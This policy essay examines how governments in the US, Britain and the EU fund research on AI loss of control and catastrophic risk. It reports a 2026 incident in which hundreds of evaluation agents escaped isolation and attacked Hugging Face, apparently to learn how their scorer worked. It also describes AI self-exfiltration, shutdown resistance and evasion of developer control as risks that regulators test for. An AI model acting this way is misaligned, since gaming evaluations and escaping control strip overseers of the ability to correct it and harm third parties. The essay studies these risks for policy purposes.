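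The military purpose also affects some of the questions. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, and DARPA holds that their benefits outweigh their risks. Someone worried about loss of control might question that, because such a system may change after it passes a test. Another challenge aims to advance AI that carries out scientific research, including research on AI, and to find ways of checking its results. Better checks would help people supervise systems that know more than they do. But the project might also bring such systems sooner, so the answer to the third question is mixed.

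For now these are only plans. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first call for interest. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a consultancy's summary, gave the expected size of projects as roughly $750,000 to $3 million or more, but organisers capped the first round at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. In late August that page listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first round had closed by then, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. DARPA's page named no winners in late October, and no awards seem to have been announced by early December. AI Forge can therefore pass the test only on its stated topics, and awards can differ widely from a solicitation, as they did for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

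Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. A governing council chooses the winning projects, which last 12 months, and sees a demonstration of the results. If the hypothetical team won, it could receive more than twice its $600,000 in a third of the time, plus access to the most advanced models. But a team that has to demonstrate something within a year has a reason to choose a fault that today's models already have.

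GovSignals reports that teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, so the US Army, a British laboratory or a private company could use the results. However, only US universities and military academies can apply for the grants, and the lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The British government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, five months after it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of the institute that runs the project. The project began with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

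British officials justified the fund in several ways. In the UK government's press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, mentioned national security, growth, public services and skilled jobs. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned in the same release that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". When the first grants went out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that people won't adopt AI they don't trust.

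The research agenda is much more specific than the ministers' remarks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects should work on either preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt to, or designing systems that don't attempt such actions. Both aims concern what an AI system might do on its own initiative, and the institute says it has in mind future models more powerful than any today. Of the three programmes, this one most clearly passes on the first two questions.

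The boundary is looser in practice. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) tells applicants that work on data privacy or hardware security is eligible if they link it to AI safety and security risks. Some applicants could surely add such a link to a project they had already planned. But reviewers had plenty of proposals to choose from. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. The success rate was therefore at most 7.5 percent, compared with NSF's 28 percent in fiscal 2020, though a first application to the British fund required only a few short statements.

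The institute described three of the 60 projects, and they don't do equally well on the test.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. To reduce the risk of deception, the researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue aims of its own. This work clearly addresses the risk of losing control of AI. The project also tries to help models judge which sources to trust, which would make almost any chatbot more accurate.

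Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues apply the economics of incentives and information to AI. They study how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and how designers might shape that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers. The results could apply to very capable systems or to shopping assistants.

The grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford is the one that may not address catastrophic risk. They are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose results should be easier to predict. They will examine whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions, and whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance. If only the technical change worked, the main beneficiary would be a company that wanted a better model for less money.

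The institute picked these three to show the fund's range, so they may not be typical. But even in a fund devoted to alignment, the third question has to be asked of each project separately.

Developers can use the results, since several of them helped to pay for the research. Recipients own what they produce, and the fund gets a free worldwide licence to use it. This makes adoption more likely than in a programme that ends with a journal article. Companies that fund the research also have some influence over the choice of projects, because each funder may score applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A company might favour research that makes its products more dependable over research that suggests it should not release them. There is no public evidence that this happened.

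The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly with public money, compared with six to 24 months for the fund's projects in general. It had planned to make decisions in November 2025, so a short project could have finished around the end of the British financial year in March. That may explain the tighter schedule, though the institute didn't give a reason. Few research groups can hire somebody and finish a serious alignment experiment in four months.

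The larger doubt is whether the fund will continue. In February 2026 ministers promised a second round for that summer. By mid-August, the AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason. A government can reduce its work on loss of control by not renewing such funding, even if the research agenda stays the same.

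### How broad should "AI safety" be?

Some researchers would object that a test like this treats catastrophic risk as the only real subject of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that the field has always been much wider. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed the references of 11 influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidate papers to 383.

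They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The least common was undesirable behaviour. Their examples of it are papers on whether an agent would accept correction and on what happens when an agent can modify its own code. So a legislator who picked one of these papers at random would be more likely to get one on messy data than one on loss of control.

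Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. They see three dangers in tying AI safety to existential risk. Researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may think the field deals only with extreme scenarios, and people who doubt those scenarios may resist safety measures in general. They still call existential risk an important consideration, and they point out that some technical problems, such as robustness to attack, matter for both present and future systems.

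Their review probably made the field look broader than it would to many people in it. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data. They did remove papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. But they also left out most preprints and all of the online forums where much of the discussion of loss of control takes place, as they acknowledge. The review is good evidence that a broad literature exists, but it can't establish what share of all safety research concerns catastrophe.

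The main argument for a narrower term is that work on catastrophic risk may otherwise be neglected. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observed that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The paper set aside many other safety and social issues to concentrate on this risk, but its authors expected fruitful collaboration with researchers on present-day safety and ethics, because many principles of existential safety have counterparts there. If officials put both kinds of work under one heading, the money will tend to go to the kind that has more applicants and is easier to measure, as may have happened with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

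Ren and colleagues want a narrower definition of AI safety research for another reason. They would limit it to goals that researchers can measurably separate from general improvements in capability. This would include some work on bias and exclude some work on alignment, so it doesn't favour either camp.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are right that a broad label is legitimate. Harm to a patient from a faulty diagnostic system is as much a safety problem as any other, and a funder who uses the word "safety" broadly isn't deceiving people. But the total for "AI safety" is misleading when a minister or agency head cites it in answer to a question about catastrophe. If a country spent £100 million under that heading, including £3 million on loss of control, the answer to that question would be £3 million, even though the total is accurate.

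A funder could keep the broad label and publish which type of AI failure each grant studies. The British institute already does something similar by running separate funds. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund for subjects such as cyber-attacks and misuse, and 20 projects on the resilience of systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Neither has to compete with alignment research in one solicitation. NSF could copy this at little cost, but a public "loss of control" tag would also make those grants easy for a hostile reader to find.

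## When governments fund catastrophic-risk research by name

American officials have mostly avoided phrases such as "loss of control" when they name research programmes, partly because a blunt name makes a grant easy to attack. But elected governments have sometimes used such language. In 2022 Congress wrote "existential risk" into a federal law, and in 2025 the European Commission advertised a contract for work on loss of control. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), in which Britain's ARIA explained its own programme, quotes the statement on extinction risk from AI. Accountability therefore doesn't always prevent explicit language. In the European and American cases, officials could point to a law or a security mission that made the subject part of their job.

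### How "systemic risk" led to a European contract

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly regulates companies, and it puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk". Legislators defined this as a risk that arises from the abilities of the most capable models, can spread widely, and has a significant effect on the European market. The effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

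That definition doesn't mention loss of control. But the Act also has recitals, introductory passages that help people interpret the law but impose no duties. Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include weapons, cyber-attacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An official who wanted to study models that evade their operators could quote that passage.

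The Act also gave the Commission's AI Office a job it could not do without tests. Article 89 lets the office monitor whether developers comply, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. A company that received such a request would ask for the evidence. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), cites all three articles to explain why the office needed outside experts.

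The Commission had opened the tender by 2 May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that bids were due on 25 August and that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The tender was worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the values of the lots on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, which leave about €3.5 million for the others.

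| Lot | Value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber-attacks | €2 million | – |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Probably METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | Part of the remaining €3.5 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Part of the remaining €3.5 million | Probably Technopolis Group and collaborators |
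| 6. Software and methods for testing AI agents | Part of the remaining €3.5 million | – |

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, announced its award in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) and named the tender and the lot. The evidence on loss of control is less direct. In *‘You should freak out’* (2026), the Irish Times reported finding procurement records that show the Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI in late 2025 for work on the subject. The newspaper didn't name the tender, but the topic and timing fit the third lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced that the AI Office had selected it for work on sociotechnical risks but didn't name the lot.

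The contractors for the five risk lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a disaster might happen and to set thresholds for concern. They build tests that only the Commission can see and adapt public tests. They also do special studies on request and brief officials on new developments. For loss of control, a workshop might list the steps an AI agent would need to take to copy itself out of a company's computers. The contractors could then test whether a new model can complete each step.

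This is technical support for a regulator, and it leaves little room for open-ended science. The contractors have to find out whether a model is dangerous enough for the Commission to act, and they may never learn why models evade control. The hypothetical interpretability team could perhaps sell its classifier to such a project as a test for hidden deception, but it would struggle to get money for the experiments that led to the classifier. The sum is also small. If the loss-of-control lot lasts three years, as FAR.AI's work will, it provides €600,000 a year, enough for two or three technical employees.

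The legal duty meant the Commission did not have to take sides in a scientific dispute. According to The Irish Times, the second International AI Safety Report, which the EU backed, describes experts as divided over whether human extinction from AI is plausible. An official who must assess systemic risks can fund work on loss of control without claiming that a disaster is likely.

A sceptical politician could still object to the contractors. METR's head, Beth Barnes, had said on a podcast the previous year, "I am an expert telling you, you should freak out." In Washington, politicians from both parties complained about RAND's links to people with similar worries. The Commission can partly defend its choice because it advertised the work and anyone qualified could bid, but few organisations know much about loss of control.

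Europe is also a weaker test of electoral pressure than it may seem. An elected parliament and national ministers passed the AI Act, but the commissioners who enforce it are not elected, and a €1.8 million contract is a tiny part of the EU's budget. Regardless of what the law said, the official who approved the contract may have had little reason to fear a hostile speech about it.

### "Existential risk" in an American defence law

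Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence law. Its sponsors were Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. They defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years. They must also prepare a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The risks include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from emerging technologies, with AI covered only as one of those technologies.

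The Act's language was easier to defend because FEMA already prepares for disasters that nobody can predict, and a member of Congress could support a plan for feeding people after a supervolcano without holding any view about AI. Few members had to defend the Act at all, since they voted on it as part of a much larger defence law.

The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. RAND published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, with a chapter on AI. The researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They thought AI could worsen other dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war, but were very uncertain how much risk AI itself posed.

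They also recommended a larger and better coordinated programme of federally funded research. The 2022 Act had not created one. It named these risks explicitly, but it told officials only to write an assessment and a plan. This produced a useful government document, but no fund seems to have followed that would give university teams grants to study these risks as a group.

The defence law for fiscal 2026 also named an extreme possibility, artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee is to consider how the department should adopt and govern AI more advanced than today's systems, including artificial general intelligence, and how to limit its risks. It must report to Congress by 31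 January 2027.

President Trump signed that law in December 2025, six months after his administration removed "safety" from CAISI's name. The two decisions are compatible because voters pay generals to prepare for war, and asking what a much more capable AI might do is part of that preparation. But the committee's job is to write policy, and any research it recommends would need money from elsewhere.

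Security officials have paid for some research on catastrophic misuse. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that studies biological threats, described its European contract as its second major government award for biological threat evaluations, after one from CAISI. Both awards paid for research into whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. There is no comparable public record of CAISI paying outsiders to study loss of control.

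### The Great American AI Act draft

In the draft dated 2 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, used more explicit terms than any law behind NSF's or CAISI's budget. Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored H.R. 9363, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a very powerful model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of these ways:

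- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is low. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, so an event could count as a catastrophe under the draft but be far smaller than the term suggests elsewhere. Obernolte and Trahan also listed "loss of control" as a critical safety incident but didn't define it.

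The wording closely follows SB 53, a 2025 California law. Obernolte and Trahan wanted federal rules to replace state laws on AI development, and members who liked California's law would have been reluctant to support a federal version that omitted the main risks SB 53 covers. That is probably part of why Obernolte, a Republican, included such language here, though he later left it out of H.R. 9363.

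Almost all of the explicit language concerns companies. The largest developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally evades oversight. Developers would report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and could pay up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules. Private auditors would judge whether each company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would need an estimate of that risk, and would face the same lack of evidence as a funder doing a cost-benefit calculation.

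The draft also offered public money, but with much less specific instructions. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, which would also have to pay for licensing the auditors and reading their reports. One of the director's 27 duties would be to research the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, but only the duty to oversee the auditors uses the phrase "catastrophic risk". A separate part on research and development has headings for test facilities, public data, prize-style "grand challenges", shared computing and liquid cooling, and none of them mentions catastrophe.

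The interpretability team would have found one passage helpful. Obernolte and Trahan defined interpretability to include how well people can identify the causes of "deceptive, or unintended model behavior". A programme officer could have cited that definition to support an experiment on a model with a hidden goal. H.R. 9363 would support such an experiment only through a catch-all provision.

After the drafters split the bill, H.R. 9363 kept CAISI's list of security threats but lost four-fifths of the annual funding. It also lost its link to the language on catastrophic risk, which moved to the FRONTIER Act. Dividing work between committees can therefore separate the name of a risk from the budget for studying it, even if nobody involved objects to either.

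Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, listed three recent measures that address loss of control: California's SB 53, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. All three include obligations for developers. Legislators may find it easier to name a risk explicitly in rules than in budgets because a company can't comply with a rule unless it knows which harm to prevent. The company also pays most of the cost of complying, whereas taxpayers fund research grants and may want to know why.

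Rules can still create a reason to fund research, as they did in Brussels. Once officials have to decide whether a model is too dangerous, they need tests, and somebody has to develop them. Research funded for this reason tends to focus on measuring risks sooner than on understanding them.

### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

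The Great American AI Act draft was almost six weeks old when the breach happened, so the breach can't explain the draft's references to evading control. But the breach did give later proposals an example that any voter could understand. Two November surveys of Congress, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and one by MeriTalk, describe several of these proposals.

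| Proposal | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Developers must report incidents such as the loss of control over autonomous agents |
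| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST must write standards for organisations that use AI agents |
| American AI Security Act (10 November) | Developers must let the National Security Agency review powerful models before release |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act even includes resistance to shutdown among its criteria for superintelligence. Yet none of the five bills, as described, would fund research into why a model evades control. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest, because NIST would have to do technical work before it could write good standards.

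Even after the breach, not every sponsor mentioned loss of control. Under the American AI Security Act, reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An agent that ignores its instructions but has no unusual skill at hacking might pass the review. One of the bill's two sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, did list rogue agents among his subjects for the next Congress.

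Budget writers treated the danger as a cybersecurity problem. In November Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in fiscal 2027, $77 million more than the year before. MeriTalk reported that they would set aside at least $5 million of this for automated security tests and simulated attacks using AI, to help civilian agencies protect their AI systems and defend against attackers who use AI. Such work might have helped Hugging Face keep the agents out, but it would be less useful to OpenAI in understanding why so many of them joined in.

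In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess why AI systems fail and advise Congress after an incident, according to Lau and colleagues. A caucus is an informal group with no power to spend, though its members can ask appropriators for money. Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte's agreement, to require audits and disclosure from companies when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

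### What voters were asked

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. They cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that "AI and data centers" weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring reported that 56 percent of voters in the poll called the subject a "crucial or major factor".

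The poll combined two subjects that voters may see very differently, so someone who fears extinction could have given the same answer as someone whose electricity bill had gone up. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reported what seem to be the same results, 23 percent "crucial" and 33 percent "major", but described them as views on data centres alone. A separate exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. None of these figures measures support for research on catastrophic risk.

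Other surveys suggest that local complaints accounted for much of the opposition. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their communities, and 65 percent opposed them. The researchers then asked people to explain their views in their own words, and described the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

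| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Environment | 28% |
| Quality of life | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Utility bills | 10% |

Even the 13 percent who distrusted AI may not have been thinking of a catastrophe, although one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres or related construction. These measures governed what companies may build and did not require anyone to pay a tax.

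CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose data centres in their communities. An official could fairly cite this as evidence that the public wants the government to pay attention to AI's dangers, but the harm voters have in mind may be a lost job or a child's use of chatbots. The elections therefore provide little evidence of whether voters would reward spending on preventing a catastrophe. Voters had ignored such spending when the danger was floods and storms.

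Politicians may respond to the election in any case. A new committee chair who believes the result shows that voters care about AI will hold hearings on it, and an NSF officer could point to those hearings when defending a programme on loss of control. That support will probably depend on how long politicians keep interpreting the result that way.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

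Critics of explicit language often worry that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

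Hoes and Gilardi had participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm, or as beneficial, then measured how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risk but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Across the experiments, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

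This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants saw only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards.

The experiments also can't show what happens inside a funding agency. A person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a director with $10 million who hires five people to study loss of control can't spend their salaries on research into biased software. Peter Kyle's decision to remove bias from the British institute's remit shows that officials can displace work on present harms with no sign that the public has stopped caring about those harms.

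The Commission avoided part of this conflict by giving sociotechnical risks their own lot, with different contractors and a separate budget from the lot for loss of control. It still had to decide how much money to give each lot. Hoes and Gilardi's evidence suggests that an elected minister making that decision could name extinction as a risk without making voters forget about discrimination, but that most voters would care more about discrimination than extinction.
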